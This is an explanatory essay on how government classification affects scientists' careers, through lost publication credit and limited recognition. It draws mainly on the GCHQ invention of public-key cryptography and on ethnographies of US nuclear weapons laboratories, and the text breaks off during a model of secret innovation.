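# Career costs to scientists of working on classified research

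## Why scientific careers depend on openness, and what secrecy forbids

Classified research is research whose results a government makes it illegal to share with anyone who lacks official permission to see them. Governments have used it to build nuclear weapons, break codes and develop radar. The scientists who do it often have the same training as university scientists but mainly lack the right to publish. Because the scientific profession hires, funds and honors people largely for what they have published, this restriction affects nearly every part of a career. If a government took over the work of the frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and made it secret, their researchers would have to decide whether to continue it under the same restriction.

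### How a research career works in the open

A researcher who finds something new writes a paper and sends it to a journal, whose editor asks other specialists to look for mistakes. Once the paper is out, anyone in the field can repeat the work, build on it or criticize it, and those who use it cite it in their own papers. Committees that appoint professors, award grants or choose prizewinners read the papers and look at the citations, so they can judge candidates they have never met.

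Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first, a principle scientists call priority. The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1957 that property rights in science shrink to a single one, other people's recognition that a particular scientist produced the result. A mathematician, for example, cannot charge for the use of a theorem or stop a rival from using it. But recognition for being first brings other rewards. *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, by the economist Paul David (2003), lists the esteem of colleagues, easier access to research money, promotion with higher pay, positions of authority, and prizes.

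Partha Dasgupta and Paul David developed an economic explanation of why being first counts for so much in science, beginning with *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985). *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) restates it. Nobody can observe how hard a scientist is thinking, so a university that paid for effort would invite people to slack and claim they had worked. Other specialists can inspect a finished result, so pay should depend on results. But once the first scientist has published, a runner-up could copy the paper and claim to have reached the same result independently, which is often hard to disprove. The community therefore gives most of the reward to the first person and little to the second. The first person can collect it only by publishing, because nobody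 can vet a result they have not seen.

Scientists give their knowledge away and receive credit in exchange. Because a career made up entirely of races for priority would be very risky, universities add a fixed salary, usually for teaching. Dasgupta and David concluded in a later paper, *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), that this arrangement adds to reliable knowledge rather well, but that the pursuit of priority misdirects resources in many smaller ways.

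This reward system cannot work without publication. That is why Barba Navaretti and colleagues place government military laboratories outside what they call Science, even though taxpayers fund them just as they fund much university research. They draw this line based on what happens to the findings.

Scientists who do open research also keep secrets, withholding partial results for fear that a rival will use them to reach the important one. Of the structural biologists surveyed for Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), who study the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, 80 percent rarely or never share findings before a journal publishes them. But this kind of secrecy is temporary, and its purpose is to secure a publication.

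Hill and Stein chose structural biology because it let them measure the value of being first. Researchers in the field must deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps each entry hidden for two to six months until the paper appears. When two teams deposit the same structure before either entry becomes visible, they have finished the same work independently, and the order of release decides who was first. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The losers' later work also received 20 percent fewer citations, and 34 percent fewer for novices.

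Those losses are real but well short of winner-take-all, since the second paper still collected about 44 percent of the citations that the two papers received together. Scientists expect much worse, and the 822 surveyed put the citation loss at 59 percent on average. Neither figure transfers directly to classified research, because the losers in these races mostly did publish, a few months late. A scientist whose work stays secret has no paper to cite, a heavier loss than the one Hill and Stein measured. Their survey also suggests that people choosing between an open job and a secret one may overestimate what they would lose.

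### What classification forbids

US officials classify information by how much damage they judge its release would do to national security. *Removing Knowledge*, by the Harvard historian of physics Peter Galison (2004), explains that a document is Confidential if its release would cause "damage", Secret if it would cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage". Galison reports that only about 4,000 officials could classify information from scratch in 2001, and that they did so some 260,000 times. Yet the government recorded nearly 33 million further classifications that year. Any document that draws on a secret takes on the highest marking among its sources, so a scientist's paper on even a small, harmless improvement to a secret method is also secret.

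The rules for nuclear weapons work are stricter still. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about weapons is secret as soon as someone writes it down, even if the writer has never worked for the government. A weapons physicist therefore cannot send a journal an idea about weapons, even one they had at home.

To work on classified material, a scientist needs a security clearance, which is official permission, given after a background check, to see information classified up to a stated level. The scientist must also have a "need to know", meaning that the job requires the particular information. Arvin Quist, who wrote for the officials who classify documents at the US Department of Energy, points out in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that two scientists in the same organization, with equal clearances, may be unable to discuss a result because one of them has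 no need to know it. Security officials often formalize this rule by creating a compartment, a subdivision of secret work whose contents they withhold even from cleared people who do not need them.

Secret work does get reviewed, but by few people, and Quist warns that they may all lack the right expertise. Quist therefore expects more errors in classified reports than in journal articles, though this is an inference from how science generally works, not a count of mistakes. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) argues similarly that only criticism from the best experts in the world keeps research standards high. It also warns that restrictions could make militarily useful fields much less attractive to the best researchers and students.

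Scientists who do classified research must keep its secrets after they leave the job. Before seeing classified material, an American researcher signs a nondisclosure agreement that is binding for life unless the government grants a release. Many former insiders must also submit later writings for official approval, a duty known as prepublication review. Declassification, the official decision to lift secrecy from information, can free the work itself, but it tends to come slowly for science. Galison explains why with a distinction that classifiers use. The hour of a parachute drop is a "subjective" secret, which is short, easy to grasp and worthless once the troops have landed. A theory of how neutrons spread through uranium is an "objective" secret, which fills volumes and keeps its value over time. A backlog also slows declassification. In 1995 the National Research Council and the Department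 of Energy estimated that the department held about 280 million classified pages, which its reviewers would have needed 9,000 years to read.

Other people can also discover objective secrets independently, which matters for credit. Quist gives the example of the number of neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Three groups in three countries worked out the approximate number within a few weeks of each other in March and April 1939. If one group had worked in secret, the other two would have published and taken credit for the discovery. Much the same thing happened to the mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, who invented public-key cryptography in secret before academics in the United States published it.

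### Four degrees of secrecy

How much researchers give up depends on what they can still say at their next job interview. Restrictions on this vary widely and can be divided into four degrees.

Corporate secrecy is the mildest kind. A company limits by contract what its staff may publish or disclose, and enforces those limits through employment and trade-secret law. Frontier AI labs fall into this category. Companies often have reasons to relax these limits or let them lapse. Bell Laboratories kept the transistor secret for about seven months after its discovery in December 1947 while it prepared patents, but the inventors also wanted scientific priority, and their paper appeared in the *Physical Review*. David observes that some firms encourage their scientists to publish quickly, partly to recruit talented young people whose careers will benefit.

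A researcher on a classified project inside a partly open laboratory may still publish some work, for example on the chemistry of a metal, while keeping quiet about the metal's use in a warhead. *The Big Secret in the Academy Is That Most Research Is Secret*, an article from the American Association of University Professors, notes that during the Cold War the same researchers often wrote both open and classified papers. Laboratories have valued open publication as a recruiting tool. In 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission, listing the advantages of declaring broad areas of research unclassified, complained that staffing suffered while many scientists believed that joining the program meant giving up general publication. Quist, who quotes the passage, gives no hiring figures, so it is hard to know how many scientists stayed away.

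Scientists in a wholly classified laboratory have no open research alongside their secret work. Soviet specialists in the health effects of radiation worked for decades in closed clinics and filed most of their findings in classified libraries. When their successors in Belarus went public after the Chernobyl accident, foreign experts who had never seen that literature dismissed the Belarusian work as shoddy. The AAUP article attributes much of this to politics, but the experts also had no published record to check the claims against.

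A covert project is one whose existence, and not only its results, is hidden or denied. In the United States, such projects are a type of "special access program", the Pentagon's term for secret work with extra restrictions on access. The Federation of American Scientists, which has long tracked government secrecy, explains that officials may admit that an "acknowledged" program exists, whereas the existence of an "unacknowledged" one is classified. Timber Wind, a project to build a nuclear-powered rocket, was once unacknowledged. Only eight senior members of the congressional defense committees may be briefed on the most sensitive programs, which are called "waived". According to The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon’s Ecosystem Of Secrecy*, almost all such "black programs" in the 1970s and early 1980s protected the development and purchase of weapons.

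The table shows the usual rules for a researcher applying for a job elsewhere. These vary among agencies and companies, so a careful former employee checks with the old employer before writing a résumé.

| Degree of secrecy | Employer's name | Field of work | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate secrecy | Yes | Yes, often in some detail | Whatever the company has published or put on sale |
| Classified project in a partly open laboratory | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Those from the open work only |
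| Wholly classified laboratory | Usually | In general terms | None before declassification |
| Covert project | Only if the employer also has public business | No | Nothing, including that there was a project |

### How much secret work there is

Nobody knows how large the classified literature is. The most quoted figure is Galison's 2004 estimate that the classified world is five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries. He says himself that the estimate is very rough, and his own numbers support it unevenly. Two of his comparisons fit it. He put the net growth of American classified holdings in 2001 at about 250 million pages, against some 60 million added by Harvard's libraries, and he compared four million people holding clearances with half a million college professors. But his estimates of the total classified stock are 7.5 or 8 billion pages, about the size of one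 Library of Congress.

The page counts also rest on an assumption of ten pages per classified document. A government commission had assumed three in 1994, and at that rate the classified pages produced in 2001 would fall from about 330 million to 100 million, roughly as many as the government declassified that year. More importantly, Galison counted pages of every kind, including orders, cables and contracts. The AAUP article turns his estimate into five to ten secret research articles for every open one, which his figures cannot support. They do show that secret work employs many people and produces a lot of paper, an unknown share of it scientific.

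Secrecy can harm the scientists among those people in four ways. They may lose credit for what they discover. Other employers may be unable to see how good they are, which can lower their pay and limit their choice of jobs. They may have to give up ownership of what they invent, along with the company shares that make up much of the pay at AI firms. And they may find it harder to travel, emigrate or move to a competitor.

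## Lost credit: GCHQ and public-key cryptography

Three GCHQ employees invented public-key cryptography in secret between 1969 and 1974. University researchers in the United States reached the same ideas independently, published them between 1976 and 1978, and received the credit. That credit mattered a great deal because the method now protects online payments and most web traffic. GCHQ later released several of its dated papers, which let outsiders compare the two groups' work almost step by step.

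### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a key, a secret setting that both scrambled and unscrambled the text. Somebody had to deliver that key safely, usually by courier. James Ellis, a physicist by training who worked in GCHQ's communications security branch, started from this problem. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, a classified memoir from 1987, he wrote that by the 1960s the armed forces needed so many keys that they were difficult to manage. Everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret.

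Public-key cryptography lets people send secret messages without first sending a key by courier. The science writer Simon Singh explains it with padlocks in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. A receiver makes hundreds of identical padlocks and a single key, keeps the key, and leaves open padlocks at post offices everywhere. Anyone can lock a message in a box with one of these padlocks, but only the receiver can open it. In the mathematical version, the padlock is a number that the receiver publishes, and the key is a set of numbers that the receiver never sends to anyone.

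Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories about secure speech. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver would know what noise had been added and could subtract it. The receiver needed no secret from the caller because he helped scramble the call himself. Ellis then wondered whether the same method could work for ordinary written messages, and one night in bed he found a proof that it could.

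James Ellis set out his proof in a January 1970 report, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. It treats cipher machines as enormous printed tables, all public. The receiver picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the entry beside it. The sender uses that entry to choose a column in a second table and the message to choose a row, then sends back the scrambled number listed there. The receiver uses the scrambled number and the original random number to look up the message in a third table. An eavesdropper who has the tables and both transmissions would still have to search the whole first table to find the random number, and with 2^100 entries nobody could finish the search.

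Ellis's proof relied on tables that nobody could print. He stressed that he had only an existence theorem, a proof that such a system was possible, with no practical way to build one. The agency's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but no way to implement it, according to lecture slides by Cocks (2008), *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*. Mathematicians and engineers at GCHQ studied the problem several times between 1970 and 1973 without making progress.

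### Cocks's scheme, with small numbers

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973, after abandoning a doctorate in number theory at Oxford. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's idea. Cocks needed a calculation that was easy to do but hard to reverse. He thought of multiplying two prime numbers, since finding the primes again from a large product is very slow. In Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), Cocks recalls that the solution took him no more than half an hour. He wrote it up on 20 November in a short paper, *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973).

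The scheme works as follows, where "mod 35" means "the remainder after dividing by 35":

1. The receiver picks two primes, p = 5 and q = 7, keeps them secret, and publishes their product, n = 35.
2. The sender wants to send the number 2. The sender raises it to the power n and keeps the remainder: 2^35 mod 35 = 18. The sender transmits 18.
3. The receiver, who knows p and q, calculates (p − 1) × (q − 1) = 24 and looks for a number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 35 and divided by 24. That number is 11, because 35 × 11 = 385, which is 16 × 24 + 1.
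4. The receiver calculates 18^11 mod 35 = 2 and has the message.

An eavesdropper sees 35 and 18. Anyone can split 35 into 5 and 7, so this example is not secure, but no known method can split a product of two primes hundreds of digits long in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Cocks estimated that the work of encrypting and decrypting would grow only with a small power of the number of digits in n, while an interceptor's work would grow with the fourth root of n. He also splits the last step into two smaller calculations in his note. In this example, 18^5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 18^3 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so the message must be 2. Users of the later public version adopted the same shortcut to save computing time.

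That public version is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In RSA the receiver publishes two numbers, the product n and a separate power, e, to which senders raise their messages. Cocks always used n itself as the power, so Ellis called his colleague's method a special case of RSA and the differences superficial. The idea, the secret and the reason for security are the same in both methods. The differences do have some practical value, since a small e greatly reduces the computation needed to send a message, and RSA uses the same operation in both directions, which simplifies the equipment.

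### Williamson's key exchange

Cocks explained his scheme to Malcolm Williamson, a friend from school who had recently joined GCHQ. Williamson did not believe it. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a mistake. Instead he found another solution, which he described on 21 January 1974 in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). In his scheme, the two parties pass a message between them three times, each adding and then removing a layer of scrambling.

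Later that year he thought of a simpler method that lets two people create a shared key in public. Suppose both know the numbers 2 and 11. One person secretly picks 3 and sends 2^3 mod 11 = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2^4 mod 11 = 5. The first person calculates 5^3 mod 11 and the second calculates 8^4 mod 11, and both get 4, which is their key. An eavesdropper who has seen only 8 and 5 would have to work out one of the secret powers, which is very hard with large numbers.

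Williamson did not write up this method until 10 August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976). He admitted he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove that the method was secure.

### The same ideas in public

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, without a working example. Cocks records that Ellis commented, "They are where I started in 1969". In July Ellis wrote in a classified paper that they had little idea how to make it work. Patrick Bomgardner, a historian at the US National Security Agency (NSA), recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption* that they solved the problem about a month later. The method they published in November was the one that Williamson had written up that August. An NSA official had already noted in an internal memorandum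 in October that non-secret encryption was no longer secret.

The evidence for GCHQ's lead is stronger for some parts of the invention than for others. Ellis's report is more than six years older than Diffie and Hellman's conference paper, and Cocks's note is more than three years older than Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's April 1977 MIT memorandum on RSA. The two groups' earliest written descriptions of the simple key exchange are only weeks apart. The earlier date of 1974 for GCHQ's version rests on the recollections of Williamson's colleagues, although his January 1974 paper already used the same hard calculation.

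Cocks was reading *Scientific American* one lunchtime when he learned that others had found his method, he told the mathematics magazine *Chalkdust* (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*).

### Why GCHQ stayed silent for another twenty years

According to Singh, GCHQ's managers had at first ruled out a patent because an application would have revealed the method and because it was far from clear that anyone could patent mathematics. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent, Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public and block them, but his managers overruled him.

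Diffie heard a rumor about the British work and went to Cheltenham in September 1982 to meet Ellis. Diffie remembers asking him that evening how he had invented public-key cryptography, and Ellis replying, after a long pause, that the Americans had done much more with it. Ellis gave a different account in a classified memorandum, which Bomgardner summarizes. He wrote that he denied even being a cryptographer, and that when Diffie asked how he had come to invent the method, he answered "that is what you did. Who said I did?" The widely quoted remark about the Americans therefore comes from Diffie's account. It may still be accurate, since Ellis had good reason not to report an indiscretion to his employer.

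In 1984, GCHQ came close to announcing its discovery. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis's, told Singh that the agency wanted to win customers outside the military and would have benefited from the publicity. Then Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*, and GCHQ dropped the plan. By this time anyone could read the mathematics in a library, so the last thirteen years of secrecy did little to protect the method, but they kept the names of its three GCHQ inventors out of its history.

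GCHQ changed its policy because Cocks was due to present unclassified work on RSA at a conference in Cirencester in 1997. Someone there might well have asked whether he had invented RSA, and GCHQ's rules would have required him to lie. The agency instead allowed him to open his talk, on 18 December, with a short history of its contribution. Ellis had died on 25 November, aged 73. His family had known where he worked but not what he had discovered.

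### What each group received

The table lists the main rewards and honors by date.

| Year | Public inventors | GCHQ inventors |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Diffie and Hellman, then Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, publish | Papers remain classified |
| 1982–83 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found a company; MIT obtains the RSA patent | Ellis refuses to discuss his work with Diffie |
| 1996 | The company, RSA Data Security, sells for $200 million in shares | No public recognition |
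| 1997 | The Diffie-Hellman patent expires | Ellis dies in November; GCHQ discloses the work in December |
| 2002 | Turing Award to Rivest, Shamir and Adleman ($100,000) | None |
| 2010 | Hamming Medal to Diffie, Hellman and Ralph Merkle | IEEE Milestone for all three |
| 2015 | Turing Award to Diffie and Hellman ($1 million) | Cocks elected to the Royal Society; Williamson dies |
| 2020–21 | Diffie enters the NSA's Hall of Honor (2020) | All three enter the Hall of Honor (2021) |

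The money went mostly to the RSA group. The year before Security Dynamics bought their company, it made a profit of $950,000 on revenue of $11.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Technology* (1996) column. Shareholders divided the $200 million purchase price, so that figure is not what the three inventors earned. MIT, which held the patent and some of the shares, received about $10 million. Jim Bidzos, who ran the company, says in *Inside the Encryption Wars* (2022) that by 1997 no other patent had earned MIT as much, not even those on penicillin and core memory. In 2006 the data storage firm EMC paid about $2.1 billion for the successor company (Hines, *EMC Acquires RSA in $2.1B Deal*, 2006). By then it was a much larger business, so the price is weak evidence of the original idea's value.

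Diffie earned less from patents. He told the *New York Times* in 1997 that his royalties came to about $10,000, but that the invention had brought him good jobs worth more than a million dollars over 20 years. UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000) reprints the interview. Diffie had never finished his doctorate, so the published invention probably helped him a lot in getting those jobs.

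The Turing Award is computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman shared $100,000 when they won it, according to MIT News, and Diffie and Hellman later split $1 million, according to Communications of the ACM. Both awards came after GCHQ's disclosure, so the Association for Computing Machinery, which gives the award, could have included the British inventors but did not. In 2010 the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, gave Diffie, Hellman and Merkle a medal "for the invention of public key cryptography" (IEEE 2010 awards booklet) and gave the GCHQ group a Milestone, a plaque marking a historically important achievement. Ellis's widow planned to attend the ceremony.

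Comparing citations is difficult because outside researchers could not cite the GCHQ papers before 1997. Singh offers a cruder measure, a web search from about 1999 that found 1,382 pages mentioning Diffie and 15 mentioning Cocks.

The credit that Ellis, Cocks and Williamson did receive was sometimes inaccurate. The NSA's Hall of Honor biography, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, attributes the 1973 factoring system to Ellis and credits Cocks only with designing protocols. The Milestone nomination, ETHW's *Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, dates Cocks's solution to 1974 instead of 1973. Ellis had also found that colleagues in the secret world often credited him with Williamson's key exchange because he had described it to them so many times.

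Because the work had not been published at the time, some people also doubted the claim itself. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained that GCHQ had published only electronic copies and would not show the originals. Without them historians could not rule out later improvements, as the journalist Duncan Campbell reported in *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999). Diffie and other leading cryptographers accepted the claim anyway, and documents released since support it, including Ellis's original 1970 report and the 1976 NSA memorandum, which credits Williamson with a 1974 paper.

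### What they said about it

Williamson told the *New York Times* that he had felt bad when others discovered the solution, but that this was one of the restrictions of working for the government. He told Singh that he had got on with the rest of his life and that his one regret was the patent. Cocks said that nobody entered the business for public recognition. Hellman, in the same *Times* article, thought it must be really difficult for them to watch others get the credit. "But that's the agreement they made when they agreed to work in secret," he said. He also said that government cryptographers had large budgets and decades of classified literature to draw on, while he, Diffie and Merkle had worked in a vacuum.

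Ellis defended the rule on principle. He wrote in 1987 that most scientists want to publish first because knowledge becomes valuable by spreading, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it.

These statements are probably sincere, but they come from people who accepted the terms and stayed. Mathematicians who cared more about recognition may have turned GCHQ down, and no reporter interviewed them about this case. Williamson and Cocks were also speaking when or after their work became public, and Ellis died before that happened.

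### Secrecy or lack of interest?

GCHQ examined the invention seriously but never used it in the 1970s, so Ellis, Cocks and Williamson may have missed out on fame because their employer saw little value in the idea. Cocks says the agency concluded, correctly at the time, that the special hardware would cost too much for the method to save money on key delivery. Williamson guessed in 1976 that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 binary digits of key, enough to scramble perhaps 200 typed characters. GCHQ also worried about authentication, meaning how a receiver could be sure who had sent a message.

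In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance. He reasons that armies can distribute keys through their chain of command and seldom need to write securely to strangers, whereas businesses and private citizens do. He adds that the British did not see their method as a solution to key distribution, and that digital signatures never occurred to them. He is wrong about key distribution, which was the problem Ellis set out to solve. Ellis's 1970 report mentions setting keys remotely as a very profitable use of the method. Schneier's point about signatures is stronger, because Diffie and Hellman's proposal for them answered the question about authentication that was troubling GCHQ.

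Secrecy explains nearly all of the lost scientific credit. Low interest explains why no British product appeared, but the American inventors won credit long before their method was useful to many people. RSA was famous among cryptographers within a few years, yet the company selling it was running out of money in 1985 because the market was not ready. Priority does not depend on use, so if Ellis had been free to publish in 1970 and Cocks in 1973, slow computers would not have stopped other cryptographers from citing them.

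It is less clear that Cocks lost much money. Williamson pointed out that Britain did not allow patents on mathematical equations at the time, and Diffie and Hellman's American patent earned little. The large sums came from a company that spent more than a decade selling software. Without secrecy, Cocks would still have had to start or join a similar company to earn a comparable amount, and nothing suggests that he wanted to.

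Secrecy may also have been part of the reason GCHQ saw so little use for the idea. Campbell argues that an academic in Williamson's position could have taken his doubts to the best mathematicians in the world, whereas Williamson could ask only colleagues. The argument has some force, though the academics had no proof of security either. They did have many people trying to break their systems. Merkle and Hellman published another public-key scheme in 1978, based on a puzzle about adding up numbers, and Shamir broke it in 1982. RSA survived similar attacks and people came to trust it, a kind of reassurance that GCHQ's inventors could not get.

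It is also uncertain what Cocks would have achieved outside GCHQ. He got the problem there, at a time when few people elsewhere worked on cryptography, and solved it partly because he did not know how many colleagues had failed. He had already decided to leave academic research, which he thinks would have been a slower career, and he rose to chief mathematician at GCHQ. He probably would not have had Rivest's career otherwise, so the gap between their rewards overstates what he lost through secrecy. Ellis's loss is harder to discount, because the idea was his, he waited longest, and the honors came after he died.

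### Why one famous case cannot show the typical cost

The story of Ellis and Cocks is well known because outsiders rediscovered their work and it became enormously valuable. Most research, secret or open, never becomes that valuable. A typical GCHQ mathematician who solves a technical problem gives up a few modest papers, not a Turing Award, so an estimate of the usual loss based on Ellis and Cocks would be far too high.

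GCHQ was willing to release these papers because the mathematics was already public. When nobody outside has rediscovered a result, the agency has more reason to keep it secret, and the person who discovered it may never receive even late recognition. Some of the worst losses therefore remain hidden. Late official honors elsewhere, such as those for the Chinese nuclear physicist Yu Min, also go only to people whose governments have decided to talk about them.

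A fair estimate of the career costs would need a list of everyone who did comparable secret work, what they found, and what happened to them afterwards. No agency has published such a list, and it might include other people who discovered public-key cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed that his agency had also discovered the method in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but nobody has substantiated this. When the historian David Kahn asked the NSA for documents, a staff member replied that the people responsible did not want to give interviews.

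## Recognition inside secret institutions and after declassification

GCHQ gave Ellis, Cocks and Williamson no public credit for more than twenty years, but it did make Cocks its chief mathematician. Other secret institutions also reward their scientists with rank, mementoes, expensive equipment and the respect of the few colleagues who know what they have done. Many scientists have settled for these rewards, which are hard to take elsewhere and can lose value even inside the institution when its work changes.

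### Journals and conferences for cleared readers

American weapons scientists recreated much of ordinary scientific life within classified research. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a "classified community" in the national laboratories, the government research centers that did much of the nuclear weapons work. It had its own conferences, publications and committees with overlapping members, so a physicist with a security clearance could present results and hear about other people's. Westwick thinks scientists accepted secrecy partly out of patriotism and partly because doing so was practical during the Cold War.

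Before the US government began sponsoring a peer-reviewed journal for secret cybersecurity research, people doing such work had no widely recognized and secure place to publish, according to *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*, an announcement from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research. The announcement describes the journal as the first of its kind. The journal has one submission deadline a year, and its readers need access to the NSA's internal network or to JWICS, a government network for top-secret information.

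The government has released a table of contents from a secret journal, with much of it blacked out. The writer Wayne Biddle concluded that a secret journal is "a kaffeeklatsch, not a scientific forum". That seems too harsh about quality, since a small group of cleared experts can still find mistakes in a paper. His criticism is stronger when applied to credit, because authors can build a reputation among people with the right clearance, but nobody else can read or cite their papers.

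### Prestige at a weapons laboratory

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former anti-nuclear activist, made one of the closest studies of prestige in a secret laboratory. After debating a weapons scientist at a high school and liking him, he moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the man's laboratory, which had designed the neutron bomb and the MX missile's warhead. He spent two and a half years there, according to *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

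Gusterson saw nuclear tests as the laboratory's rites of passage. Each test required scientists to solve a series of hard technical problems, which bound them to the community. A successful test showed expert colleagues what a scientist could do, as a good paper does at a university.

Livermore also had attractions that few universities could match, and one scientist called it "the ultimate toy shop" because of its equipment. In MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, Gusterson explains that many of the scientists did not want an academic career, with its low pay, constant grant applications and fight for tenure, or a job in industry, where they would have had less freedom in their research. University scientists publish partly to win jobs and funding, and Livermore supplied both without requiring publications.

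Secrecy raised the scientists' standing in their own eyes. Newcomers took passing the background check as a sign that they had joined an elite. In a passage from *Nuclear Rites* that appears in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, Gusterson writes that secrecy made the scientists a privileged but somewhat isolated group, loyal to one another and inclined to police their own behavior.

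Outsiders could not see weapons designers' work, so individual designers had little chance of becoming known for it. *The Death of the Authors of Death* (Gusterson 2003) is about their prestige and creativity. Secrecy may not have been the only obstacle to fame. Gusterson (2005) followed three generations of designers and found that the first two fit a familiar pattern in the history of science, in which one generation works out the basic ideas and the next fills in the gaps. The pattern would have predicted a new burst of creativity in the third generation, but this did not happen, so its members probably had fewer big discoveries to attach their names to.

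The scientists also missed being able to talk about their work. At home, they could not describe a frustrating problem at work in any detail, and one wife learned what her husband worked on only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. When local churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s, some of its Christian scientists suffered badly. Gusterson told MIT News that weapons scientists had "really mortgaged their careers to American national defense".

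Debra Rosenthal heard more complaints when she interviewed scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, two other weapons laboratories, for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990), which the Los Alamos Study Group also quotes. Some said that academics refused to send them early copies of papers. One remembered his doctoral adviser warning him that he would be lost forever to civilization. Most regretted that their secret research did nothing to advance their disciplines. A young Los Alamos designer complained that nobody reviewed the work, so people could do it very badly without anyone knowing, and that his colleagues thought the physics of 1955 was the latest. If he was right, the secret conferences and committees that Westwick describes did not always provide serious criticism.

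Neither author measured how common these feelings were, and both spoke mostly to people who had taken the job. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, also had reason to choose the unhappier passages.

Internal prestige lasts only as long as the institution values the work. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and in 1997 the anthropologist Laura McNamara began six years of observation at Los Alamos. Her paper *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) describes a senior engineer who had decorated his office with posters, hats, T-shirts, certificates and photographs from twenty years of tests. He found it hard to attract new staff and asked her, "how do you save a dying culture?" Other staff joked that they were dinosaurs. The engineer's certificates meant most to people who had worked on the same tests, whereas a university physicist whose specialty goes out of fashion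 still has papers that people elsewhere can read.

### Careers that are only partly secret

Laboratories can reduce these losses by leaving some of each scientist's work open. Jill Trewhella argued for this at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *National Laboratories and Universities* (2005). Classified work cannot go through open grant competitions and journal review, so she wanted scientists to test their basic ideas through those channels before applying them in secret. She added that open work makes a career more attractive to scientists interested in classified problems.

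Trewhella's plan needs reliable barriers between the open and secret work, proper review on both sides and strong partnerships with good universities. David Mao of the Carnegie Institution gave an example from high-pressure physics and chemistry, where university scientists do no classified work but their theoretical knowledge has been valuable to defense programs.

The workshop report has no figures on recruitment or on the quality of classified research, so the argument is based on the experience of people who worked in or with the laboratories. Miriam John of Sandia warned that many people believed outside collaborations had declined dramatically. She thought the laboratories had done better than that, but said the barriers, including new rules on foreign visitors and conference attendance, were higher than ever.

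The physicist Richard Garwin's career shows how well combining secret and public work can go. He helped design the hydrogen bomb as a young man, and *Richard Garwin* (2025), a reposted *New York Times* article, reports that his role stayed hidden for 50 years, even from his family. Meanwhile, he advised presidents and campaigned against the nuclear danger. Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025), in *Remembering Richard Garwin, physicist and science adviser*, also credit him with contributions to reconnaissance satellites, medical technology and information technology. President Obama gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 2016. Many of his achievements were public even while his work on the bomb was secret. Few scientists have his range, so most should expect less from a mixed career.

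### Why some researchers choose secrecy for risky ideas

Secrecy can also let a researcher try something that an open institution would forbid. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) explain why with a mathematical model of internal secrecy, in which researchers keep details from their own managers. Such concealment is easier in an agency that restricts information to people who need to know it.

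In the model, a researcher has an idea and a manager decides whether to put it to use. A pilot study would show whether the idea is any good and might improve it. Both the pilot and the deployment can cause political damage, such as blame for wasting public money or for harming test subjects. Whoever takes a step suffers the full damage from it, while the other person suffers only a fraction, x, for working in the same place. In an open agency the manager has to approve the pilot and so suffers the full damage from both steps. In a secret agency the researcher can run the pilot without asking. She suffers the full damage from the pilot but only a fraction of the damage from deployment.

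Suppose both people face the same costs, k for the pilot and c for deployment. Let λ be the chance that the pilot convinces the manager, and V the expected value of the project if it does. The manager approves a pilot only if λ(V − c) is greater than k. The researcher runs one in secret if λ(V − xc) is greater than k. Because x is less than 1, some ideas meet her condition but not his, even though they want the same things.

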